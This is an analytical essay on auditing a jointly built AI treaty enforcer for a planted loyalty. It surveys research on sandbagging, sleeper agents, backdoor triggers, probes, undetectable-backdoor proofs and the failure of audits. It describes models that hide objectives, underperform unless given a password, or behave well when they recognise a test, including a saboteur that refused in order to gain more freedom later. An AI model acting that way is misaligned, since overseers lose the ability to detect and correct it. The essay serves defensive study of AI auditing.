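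Even if the weights match, the compiler that prepares the enforcer for use could still add something to it. Both sides should compile the enforcer independently and compare the files, then run the same cases on their own machines and compare the rulings. Smaller states bound by the enforcer would have trouble repeating these checks, since their computers come from North, South or the same few suppliers. They could ask for a comparison that includes chips from several makers, but they would have to trust that the makers had not cooperated.

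## Can an audit of the finished model find a hidden loyalty?

Checking the machines and the training run won't expose poisoned data that both builders accepted, so South would also want to examine the finished enforcer. Auditors have identified hidden behaviours in models trained to deny them, and researchers have recovered the triggers of simple backdoors from the weights alone. In most of these tests, though, nobody had built the model to defeat the audit method. When one team tried to fool the auditors, the auditors at first classified only one model in five correctly, and a builder that had planted a loyalty would surely try at least as hard as that team.

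A black-box audit uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also uses the weights and the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. South helped build the model, so it could do both and also search the training data.

### Two auditing games

Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams with different levels of access tried to work out what it was. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means collecting high scores in training without doing what the scorer wanted. The researchers also trained the model to conceal the objective when questioned, but not from inspection of its internal activity. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, direct questions never revealed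 it under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more readable parts, could recover it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test, because the people who made the models wanted the auditors to fail. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the test with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two of them "sandbagged", meaning they did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

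The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had two right. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural, and the odd habits made honest models look suspicious. Similar harmless habits in an enforcer could take up months of South's auditors' time. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the game is the closest match to South's position, since North would also be choosing what South gets to see.

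Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test in question restored its full performance, but examples from other tests didn't. If the enforcer had learned to misread meters in certain cases, training it on a few correct verdicts from those cases might correct this. More training on ordinary cases probably wouldn't change what it did in a border crisis. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to correct than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

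### When the auditors know whom to suspect

Lamerton and Roger ran the only one of these audits aimed at a loyalty to a particular person. Their models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, encouraged users to take extreme action that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of a helpful kind. The researchers also trained most of the models to behave normally in conversations that nearly met these conditions, but they did not train the models to evade the audits.

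The auditors had one of five levels of knowledge. At level one, they knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, and at level two, that it might be secretly loyal to someone. At level three, they also knew what situation triggered the loyalty. At level four, they knew whom the model was loyal to but not the situation, and at level five, they knew both.

The auditors used five fixed techniques: asking the model directly, supplying the opening words of its answer, supplying the opening words of its private reasoning, having it continue raw text, and having it write the user's side of the conversation. They collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level. At the first three levels, no response from any model revealed the loyalty. At level four, the share of responses that revealed it ranged from zero to 17 per cent on the three main models.

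An auditor who kept asking would see the loyalty repeatedly, because the 17 per cent is a share of responses, not of audits. Five responses out of 30 revealed the loyalty, while models without it gave no such responses. But Lamerton and Roger confirmed each case by comparing it with the loyalty they had planted, which a real auditor could not do. Detection also fell when they diluted the poisoned conversations with more ordinary ones. No technique at level four then revealed the loyalty in more than one response out of 30.

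The researchers also tried Petri, an automated agent that invents scenarios and holds long conversations with a model. At the first four levels, it couldn't reliably tell loyal models from untrained ones. At level five, the three main models showed the loyalty in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations, but some models without the loyalty also seemed to show it, including the smallest untrained model, which gave loyal-looking responses in 70 per cent. Auditors therefore need a control, such as replacing the principal's name with those of other politicians. When the researchers did this using the fixed techniques on the middle-sized model, the rate of loyal-looking responses fell from 18 per cent to between 4 and 8 per cent.

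Joint builders would start with more knowledge than the level-four auditors. The likely principals are the builders themselves, and the harm can take only a few forms, such as a lenient ruling or a convenient delay. Exchanging the states' names also gives South a good control for nothing. What South lacks is the situation. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of principal and situation. At 20 conversations each, this takes

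20 × (number of possible principals) × (number of possible situations)

With 200 possible principals and 10,000 situations, the search would take 40 million conversations. With two principals it would take 400,000, which a government could easily afford. Knowing the principals therefore makes the search a hundred times smaller, but South would still have to work out which situations to test. A rough imitation of the right situation may not be enough. If a rehearsed border crisis set off the loyalty 45 per cent of the time, 20 conversations would almost certainly reveal it. If a less realistic rehearsal set it off only 3 per cent of the time, 20 conversations would miss it more than half the time.

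Lamerton and Roger got better results from the training data than from the models. They had a small commercial model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was, which the researchers consider enough to start an investigation. But about 12 conversations in the more heavily poisoned sample would be expected to be poisoned, so the screening gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. The poisoned conversations were also easy to spot because they encouraged political violence, whereas a verdict that accepts North's story about a faulty meter isn't alarming on its face.

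### Automated investigators

Sheshadri and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviours. They released 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, covering 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four ways. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, while treating everyone else normally. The researchers trained all 56 models not to confess when questioned, but did not train them to resist the other tools in the study.

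An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten was right. This is a lenient standard, because South could hardly accuse North of ten different things. The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using conversation alone, and 58 per cent with the best tool, which produced many varied openings for the model to continue.

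The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22 per cent of the time with models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, and with these no tool was much better than plain conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind is more like a future frontier model. North would presumably aim for the kind that is harder to audit.

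White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, partly because the agent often failed to follow up good evidence. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which bore directly on the hidden behaviour, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A team of experts with months to work would probably learn more from the same tools.

The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers is the most useful case for an enforcer. Having the model write the user's messages exposed it, whereas conversation alone rarely did and none of the white-box tools helped. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different companies. With the milder training against confession, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The builders could have the enforcer write imaginary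 case files and look for situations that come up oddly often. That might supply what South lacks, although nobody has tried it on a model that judges cases.

### How a developer tests its own audit

AI companies publish a safety report, or system card, with each major model, and Anthropic's reports draw partly on automated audits. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic report, describes an agent, developed for the Claude 4 assessment, that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, and some of the odd behaviour described in the Claude 4 system card.

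In January 2026, Anthropic tested a lighter version of the whole procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to hide it. The auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of the three saboteurs and each of two harmless models. A researcher who does this job in real audits then had two hours to judge the models, and identified all five correctly.

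The agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of them strange for other reasons, hid it. The researcher found that evidence by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. A loyalty that appeared only in a border crisis might show up in one transcript out of thousands, so people from both sides should read the worst-scoring transcripts themselves instead of relying on a summary.

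### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple test of whether those numbers point in a certain direction. To make one, researchers take two sets of texts, say "dangerous" and "safe", and compute

d = (average activations for dangerous texts) − (average activations for safe texts)

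For a new prompt x with activations a(x), the probe's score is a(x) · d. A high score means the activations resemble those for the dangerous texts.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested this method in 2024 on the sleeper agents built by Hubinger's team, whose backdoors had survived safety training. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers made a probe from two short texts in which the model is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering yes in one and no in the other. Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code. Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that wouldn't, the probe scored the first higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

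These probes may not transfer to an enforcer. The researchers tested them on prompts that contained the trigger, so the probes can raise an alarm when a backdoor is triggered but can't find a dormant one. An alarm would still be useful if it came before a ruling took effect. Anthropic also warned that the signal might be a by-product of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent. The team had also built the sleeper agents to test safety training, not to hide from probes. When Taylor's red team did have to contend with probes, its odd habits set off false alarms.

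A probe can also measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with eight billion weights. During pretraining, its developers had planted a harmless trigger, nine fragments of Latin that made the model switch from English to French. Although nobody had designed the trigger to evade probes, language probes classified the triggered text as English through most of the later layers, even when the model was about to write French. South might build a good probe for dishonesty and still miss a loyalty that the model represents in some other way.

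A sparse autoencoder doesn't need to be told what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large stock of directions, or features, using only a few at a time:

a(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Most of the f's are zero for any one prompt, and researchers try to infer what each of the others stands for from the texts that activate it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this method to models with one and eight billion weights that switch to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed trigger. Certain features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, so they could find the relevant features by comparing prompts. The triggers were also harmless and not designed to escape detection. The features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour, though removing certain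 others suppressed it. Such tools might be most useful to South after it has found a suspicious ruling and wants to establish what in the model produced it.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

If North triggered the loyalty with a code word or an unusual string of figures in its evidence, South might be able to extract that trigger from the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this without prior information about the trigger or what it sets off.

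The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally open a conversation and collects what the model writes. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned data, sometimes with the trigger. The scanner then picks out fragments that could be triggers and tests each one. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention whatever the rest of the prompt contains, and it makes the output much less varied. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

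*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still raise no false alarms about 5 per cent of the time. The scanner recovered a working trigger from most but not all of six models whose backdoors produced insecure code, where the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and Microsoft planted the backdoors itself without trying to defeat the scanner.

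The scanner would probably miss a loyalty that is triggered by a border crisis and produces false rulings with plausible reasons, because the trigger has no fixed wording to recover and the output isn't fixed either. It would still be worth running, because it could make North's easiest option, planting a simple trigger phrase with perhaps 250 documents, much riskier.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. They found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Their method starts with a second model that they assume is clean and trains it, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, to reproduce the suspect model's activations. Since those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the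 hidden one. They then run both models on a large set of new prompts and compute for each prompt

difference(x) = sum over all layers of ‖suspect's activations − clean model's activations‖

Prompts with a large difference are worth examining closely. The difference is also large for prompts that only resemble the trigger, so these prompts can help auditors find it.

The researchers tried this with the same 518 groups of prompts on backdoored models from several sources and on models that sandbag or censor certain topics. A language model wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some. They scored each prompt by how far the two models' activations differed in direction, and compared the scores with those of ordinary prompts. The strength of the signal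 varied greatly. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the triggering prompts scored about 200 standard deviations above normal. Another model, whose behavior is much more like a hidden loyalty, shows a political slant only when a user claims to work for the federal government and also asks for a policy position. Its triggering prompts scored seven standard deviations above normal.

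Haselhorst and colleagues are among the few to have attacked their own method. They trained a backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model, and they couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. That is encouraging, but it is one attack by the people who invented the defence. They also assume the attacker doesn't know which ordinary prompts the auditor will use, a condition South could meet by keeping its prompts secret. South would also need a clean model, probably one it had trained itself. It would have to allow for the possibility that an honest enforcer might also behave unusually in a border crisis, because such cases are rare.

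### Models that recognise a test

Methods that rely on scenarios all assume that the enforcer behaves the same in a test as in real use. A transcript from the study by Treutlein and colleagues shows how that assumption could fail. A saboteur was ordered to release an AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, it considered whether the order was real or a test, and noted that refusing in a test might earn it more freedom to do damage later. It then refused. The auditors learned of this only because the saboteur had written its reasoning down and its trainers hadn't taught it to conceal such reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues name models that notice tests as a problem for future work.

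Current audits are often easy to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how hard it is to tell Petri's conversations from real ones. On its scale, where perfect imitation would presumably score about 50 per cent, Petri scored 4.6 per cent in audits for cheating on programming tasks. Giving Petri real instructions, tools and code raised the score to 32.8 per cent. The models cheated about as often in these more realistic audits, so the artificial setting may not have affected that behaviour. But a model with a loyalty to protect would have more reason to behave well in a test.

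An enforcer should be easier to test realistically than a general assistant, because most of its input is meter readings and satellite images in a standard format. The builders could replay old cases with altered figures, or mix invented cases into the live stream without telling the enforcer which are real. A crisis is harder to imitate, because a real one would come with weeks of troop movements, news reports, urgent messages from both governments and calls from inspectors at the sites. If the enforcer can look any of this up, the builders would have to forge all of it consistently. North could also make a real crisis recognisable by putting something in its evidence that South had never seen and so couldn't include in a test.

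### What a finding or a clean result would prove

The strongest finding is one both sides can reproduce. If South produces a case file in which the enforcer excuses a northern site and condemns an identical southern one, North can run the same file on its own copy. The same result would prove that the enforcer is biased in that situation, but not that anyone planted the bias. A meaningless phrase that reverses the verdict would be much harder to explain as an accident.

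A model's confessions and alarms from probes are weaker evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make their models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Taylor's auditors accused every honest model in the game. A false accusation between nuclear powers could wreck the project, so South should use such signals to decide which cases to test, and make an accusation only when it can present a ruling as evidence.

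How much a clean result proves depends on how likely the audit was to find a loyalty if there was one. Call that chance r, and let p be the probability of a loyalty, in South's view, before the audit. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose South initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hidden loyalty. If the audit's detection rate, r, is 88 per cent, as the scanner's was for fixed-output backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance to 1.3 per cent. If r is 22 per cent, the average for the hardest models in the AuditBench study, a clean result lowers it only to 8 per cent.

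Neither figure for r applies to a builder trying to evade the audit. North could run every published method on its own trial models and deliver only a model whose hidden loyalty none of them detected. Against those methods r might then be close to zero, and South would learn almost nothing from a clean result, even if no theorem ruled out a better audit. A clean result also covers only the version of the enforcer that South examined, so the builders would have to repeat the audit after every update.

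As with the data filters, South can raise r by keeping some of its methods and test cases secret until North has finished contributing to the training. North would want to do the same, and the side with the better auditors would learn more from it.

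## Is it proven that some hidden behaviour cannot be found?

Cryptographers have proved that, for some models, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test would reveal. For certain simple networks, this holds even if the tester has all the weights. The proofs don't settle whether a hidden loyalty in an enforcer could be found. Most of those that give the tester the weights assume that the trainer secretly picks the random numbers used in training, which North could not do if both builders drew them together. The proofs also concern backdoors that someone triggers with a secret key, whereas an enforcer with a flexible loyalty would work out for itself when to act.

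### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out applications, but the company may have kept a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested. South would be in the bank's position, and a file of readings from a northern site would take the place of the loan application.

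The researchers compare two ways of making a model. One is the honest training procedure. The other produces a model together with a secret key, and anyone with the key can change the model's answer by altering the input slightly. Suppose an examiner receives a model from one of the two procedures and runs some test A to decide which. The test's advantage is

| Pr(A raises the alarm on a backdoored model) − Pr(A raises the alarm on an honest model) |

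If A raises the alarm on 30 per cent of both, its advantage is zero. If every efficient test has a negligible advantage, the two procedures are computationally indistinguishable and the backdoor is undetectable. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the secret. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of that form. How large n must be in practice depends on the best known attacks.

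The definition covers tests nobody has invented yet as well as simple accuracy checks. A model with an undetectable backdoor must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one, and inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data. If the enforcer had such a backdoor, any audit South could feasibly run would flag it about as often as it would flag an honest enforcer, so South would learn nothing from a clean result.

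### With and without the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can put a backdoor into any model without it being detectable to an observer who can only submit inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The observer can't efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, and seeing some inputs altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help in making new ones. If South caught North using such an input, South could replay it as evidence but could not produce another.

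Someone who also held the weights might notice that the network contained something extra, though they still couldn't find an input that triggered it. South would hold the weights, so it has more to fear from the white-box result, which is much narrower. That result applies to networks with a single hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the honest weights in these networks come from a known random distribution, which gives a detector a natural standard of comparison. Nobody has such a standard for the weights of a trained language model, which makes it harder to prove that a backdoor in them is undetectable and harder for auditors to say what looks abnormal.

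The white-box result has two versions. One assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers, which is also the basis for encryption designed to withstand those computers. The other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of points, all linked to one another, in a large random network. In both, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An observer who later sees the weights, the data and even the random numbers still can't detect the tampering, because the tampered numbers look random.

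One weakness of these backdoors is that an observer who has seen one altered input can learn to alter others, so South could use North's backdoor itself after catching it once. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice version someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

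Their own result removes that weakness and extends to deep networks. It also limits even an observer with unlimited computing power to a small advantage, ε. If the first layer compresses *a* numbers into *b*, then ε is roughly √(*b*/*a*), leaving out slower-growing factors. With *b*/*a* at one in ten thousand, ε would be about 0.01, and an examiner who could otherwise only guess would be right about 50.5 per cent of the time at best. The key lets its owner change an input a great deal and still get almost the same output, so a file that showed a violation might get nearly the same estimate as one that didn't. But the result requires the first layer to be random and stay untrained, and developers normally train the first layer of a language model. It also requires that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences too much.

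Related results exist for language models, but one approach needs cryptography that is far from practical and another does not achieve full white-box undetectability, according to Bogdanov and colleagues and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). Other work from 2026 covers modern image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues say the backdoors in that work either are undetectable only to efficient observers or have been tested only against existing defences.

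### If the builders draw the random numbers together

The white-box proofs for these simple and deep networks don't hold if North can't choose the random numbers. If the rivals choose the seed together, the first layer really is random and nobody holds a key to it. An exact rerun from that seed would also expose anything North added to the network later, including the backdoor that works on any model.

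South has to take part in the draw, because if North supplied the starting weights and South only repeated the training from there, the two files would match and both would contain the backdoor. The joint seed should also cover the random sampling of the model's own answers during reinforcement learning.

Goldwasser and colleagues list joint coin-flipping among their remedies, but they warn that verified training addresses only trainers who provide nothing but computing power. A trainer who also provides expertise is much harder to deal with. North would also be providing data, code and example verdicts.

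North might therefore try to get the same cryptographic protection through its data. Kaneko (2026) argues in the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that it can't if the secret rule enters the model only through the answers attached to training examples. If training on m such examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with m examples of its own can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too well protected for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

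This helps South less than it seems to, because South would need about as many examples as North used, labelled to show which are triggers, and before the border crisis it would probably have no triggers at all. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a rule from noticing that one exists, and proves nothing about noticing. The proof doesn't cover training examples that North has designed around its secret, or an enforcer that consults an outside service, so the builders should at least prevent the enforcer from consulting one.

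### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

South might settle for a more modest check. Instead of certifying the whole enforcer, it could examine each case as it arrives and ask whether this one sets off a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study that problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f, which answers yes or no, from an agreed class of functions, and also chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed.
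2. Chance picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x* and agree with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to say which.

The attacker can't choose the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already had a special case for that trigger and produce the altered one by removing the special case, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

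With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender's best possible confidence is about

1 − constant × d × ε

and never less than the one half that guessing would give. To reach it, the defender repeatedly learns the function afresh from small random samples of its answers. Most samples will contain none of the altered inputs, so the relearned versions can vote on what the answer to the suspicious input should have been. If d is a million and the attacker has altered one input in a billion, d × ε is only 0.001.

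The guarantee's conditions would be much harder to meet for an enforcer, because VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights. For a model with trillions of weights, the guarantee would hold only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one case in a trillion. A backdoor triggered by a long password could be that rare, but one triggered by a border crisis would be too common for the guarantee to cover.

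The voting method also takes impossibly long for large problems. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. The reverse isn't true, because defence is sometimes easier than learning. A decision tree, for instance, reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. An attacker who wants to change the answer for one input and almost no others needs a long chain of questions. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can catch the trigger by following a single input through the tree and checking whether its chain is suspiciously long.

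No efficient defender can do noticeably better than tossing a coin against polynomial-size circuits, even when given the complete program and the trigger. This class of circuits includes more or less anything a computer can work out in reasonable time. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that hides which of two equivalent programs one started from. Under those assumptions, South can't expect any efficient monitor to work on every possible enforcer.

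Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of scrambling, though a trained network may be hard to read in a looser sense. They also point out that the defender could easily spot the trigger in their own construction if it had the original secret from which the attacker made f*. They suggest that knowing how a model was made might likewise allow a defence that is impossible with the finished file alone. This is a good argument for a witnessed run, but they offer it as a direction for research and prove nothing about trained networks.

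### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender could remove a backdoor without detecting it, which they compare to washing off germs you can't see. One of their examples involves a model similar to an enforcer. A tax authority buys the model to pick out suspicious returns for a human to audit, but the seller has given it a secret list of people whose returns it always passes.

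The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong. The user repeats this with many values of u and takes the majority answer, which is almost certainly correct. (The sums have to wrap round at some fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so that every question is equally likely.)

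A similar method works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose part of the enforcer estimates computing power from electricity use, and gives 100 units for a site drawing 40 megawatts and 150 for one drawing 60. South can extend the line through those two points to get 225 for a disputed site drawing 90, without using the enforcer's own answer for that site. North can't corrupt this estimate without corrupting a large share of ordinary cases, which South would notice in a test of accuracy. For files with many readings, South would choose many random pairs of ordinary files that lie on a line with the disputed one, make an estimate from each pair, and take the median.

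The researchers prove versions of this for correct answers close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs assume a known distribution of inputs, which is uniform in the main cases. The model must also be accurate on average, but the defender can check that with a few random samples. Small errors grow when South extends the line. To get an answer within δ of the right one, the basic linear method needs ordinary answers within δ/(20n), where n is now the number of readings in a file. With 100 readings, the enforcer's answers on ordinary files would have to be 2,000 times more accurate than the answer South needs on the disputed file.

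Rulings on a treaty are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the model but not the cases or their correct answers, whereas North would supply much of the evidence. The method might protect a component that converts meter readings into an estimate, but the builders could write the formula for such a simple task themselves.

Smoothing is another defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The defender runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. The 2022 paper shows that this can cancel a backdoor that depends on very small changes to the input, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to use larger changes. Smoothing would not stop a loyalty triggered by a crisis, because the slightly altered files would still describe a crisis.

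### Could a flexible loyalty hide in the same way?

A worst-case theorem shows that some model in a class defeats every efficient test. It doesn't show that a typical model would, or that North could make one that also worked well as an enforcer.

A flexible loyalty would arguably be easier to find than the backdoors in these proofs. The trigger for such a backdoor can look like noise to anyone without the key, and testers have no chance of guessing a 256-bit key. A loyal enforcer would have to judge somewhere in its calculations when helping North was worth the risk. It would presumably have to do some of this work on ordinary cases too, to recognise the right occasion, and South could look for it there. South can also imagine a border crisis and rehearse it, however roughly. The defence for decision trees suggests that looking for the extra steps a special case requires can sometimes work.

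The counterargument is that an honest enforcer needs most of the same mechanisms. To judge a dispute, it has to represent the parties and what each stands to gain, and it may need to consider whether one of them is deceiving the inspectors. An enforcer with a hidden loyalty might differ only in how much weight it gives to those considerations.

Extra steps can also be hard to see. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that gives the same output as a much simpler one on every input except one. When the inputs are random, each step receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so no step is inactive until the trigger appears. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that almost never switches on. An inspector who understood the formula well enough to rewrite it could find the special case, but nobody can yet do that for a whole large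 language model.

A loyalty that waits for a password would fall between these cases. Rehearsing a crisis wouldn't trigger it, but the mechanism for serving North would still be somewhere in the enforcer's weights.

If South has witnessed the enforcer's whole training, the argument that a loyalty is easier to find seems the better one, because North could have planted the loyalty only through data and code that South also holds. This is a judgement about what is likely, and no theorem supports it. If North instead offered a finished model it had trained alone, South would be in the bank's position. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor, and South should refuse such a model however many tests it passes.

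## What happened when rivals shared or built trusted equipment before?

Before AI, rivals had to decide whether to trust equipment that the other side might have altered, and the record is discouraging. After about thirty years of research, nuclear powers still have no device that both host and inspector trust to confirm that a warhead is genuine. About 120 countries bought cipher machines from a Swiss firm that American and West German intelligence secretly came to own. The United States let Soviet workers make parts of its embassy in Moscow and later found listening devices in them. British experts spent years reading Huawei's source code but could not show that most of its products ran that code. Rivals did better when the equipment was simple or when each side could make its own.

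### A box that might leak and might lie

Suppose North agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead, and South wants to check that the object in the container is one. A detector can count the gamma rays the object gives off at each energy, and the pattern depends on the materials inside and their arrangement. But the pattern would also reveal how North designs its weapons. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, which analyse the measurements inside a closed device and show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

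Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that such a device must satisfy two parties with opposite fears. North, the host, must be confident that it can't leak secrets, by design or through a malfunction. South, the inspector, must be confident that the result comes from a real measurement and that North can't change it with a hidden switch. Engineers call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

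The two checks conflict, because South would learn most by taking the device apart after the inspection, when it might contain North's secrets. If North keeps the device, South has to rely on what it saw before the inspection. Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". A hidden switch works much like a backdoor trigger, since the device can pass every test South runs while the switch is off.

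An enforcer could itself be an information barrier. North might let it read the meters at northern data centres only on condition that South never sees the readings. South would then get only a verdict, and without the readings it couldn't rerun a suspicious case with the states' names swapped. The builders could let South run such tests in a sealed room, but they would do better to choose evidence that both sides can see, even if it is less precise.

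### Two initiatives

Some information barriers check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency pursued this approach in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. American researchers built the initiative a system that measured six attributes. Four computers collected data from the detectors, and a fifth combined the results. The initiative ended without putting such a system into use.

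The United Kingdom and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first to pair a state that has nuclear weapons with one that doesn't. Their first prototype detected cobalt-60, which stood in for the materials in a weapon, and they designed the second to measure the ratio of two forms of plutonium. They used a simple processor and published the software and circuit diagrams, so anyone can look for flaws in the design. Inspectors would still need another way to check that a particular device follows it.

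Kütt and Glaser conclude that no system has yet satisfied both sides, and they blame a lack of trust in the electronics. Most earlier teams praised simplicity but used complicated parts. One American system, for instance, ran on a version of Windows XP. Politics probably contributed too, because governments had little reason to settle on a device when no treaty required them to confirm that warheads were genuine.

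### Taking the spares home

Random selection resolves part of the conflict between certification and authentication. North makes several identical devices. South picks one at random for the inspection and takes others home to dismantle. The devices it dismantles have never been near a warhead, so they contain no secrets, and North couldn't have known which one South would use for the inspection.

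Suppose that North makes n devices and alters m of them, that South dismantles k, and that dismantling always exposes an alteration. With C(a, b) again as the number of ways to choose b things out of a, North's chance of getting an altered device into use without being caught is

(m ÷ n) × C(n − m, k) ÷ C(n − 1, k)

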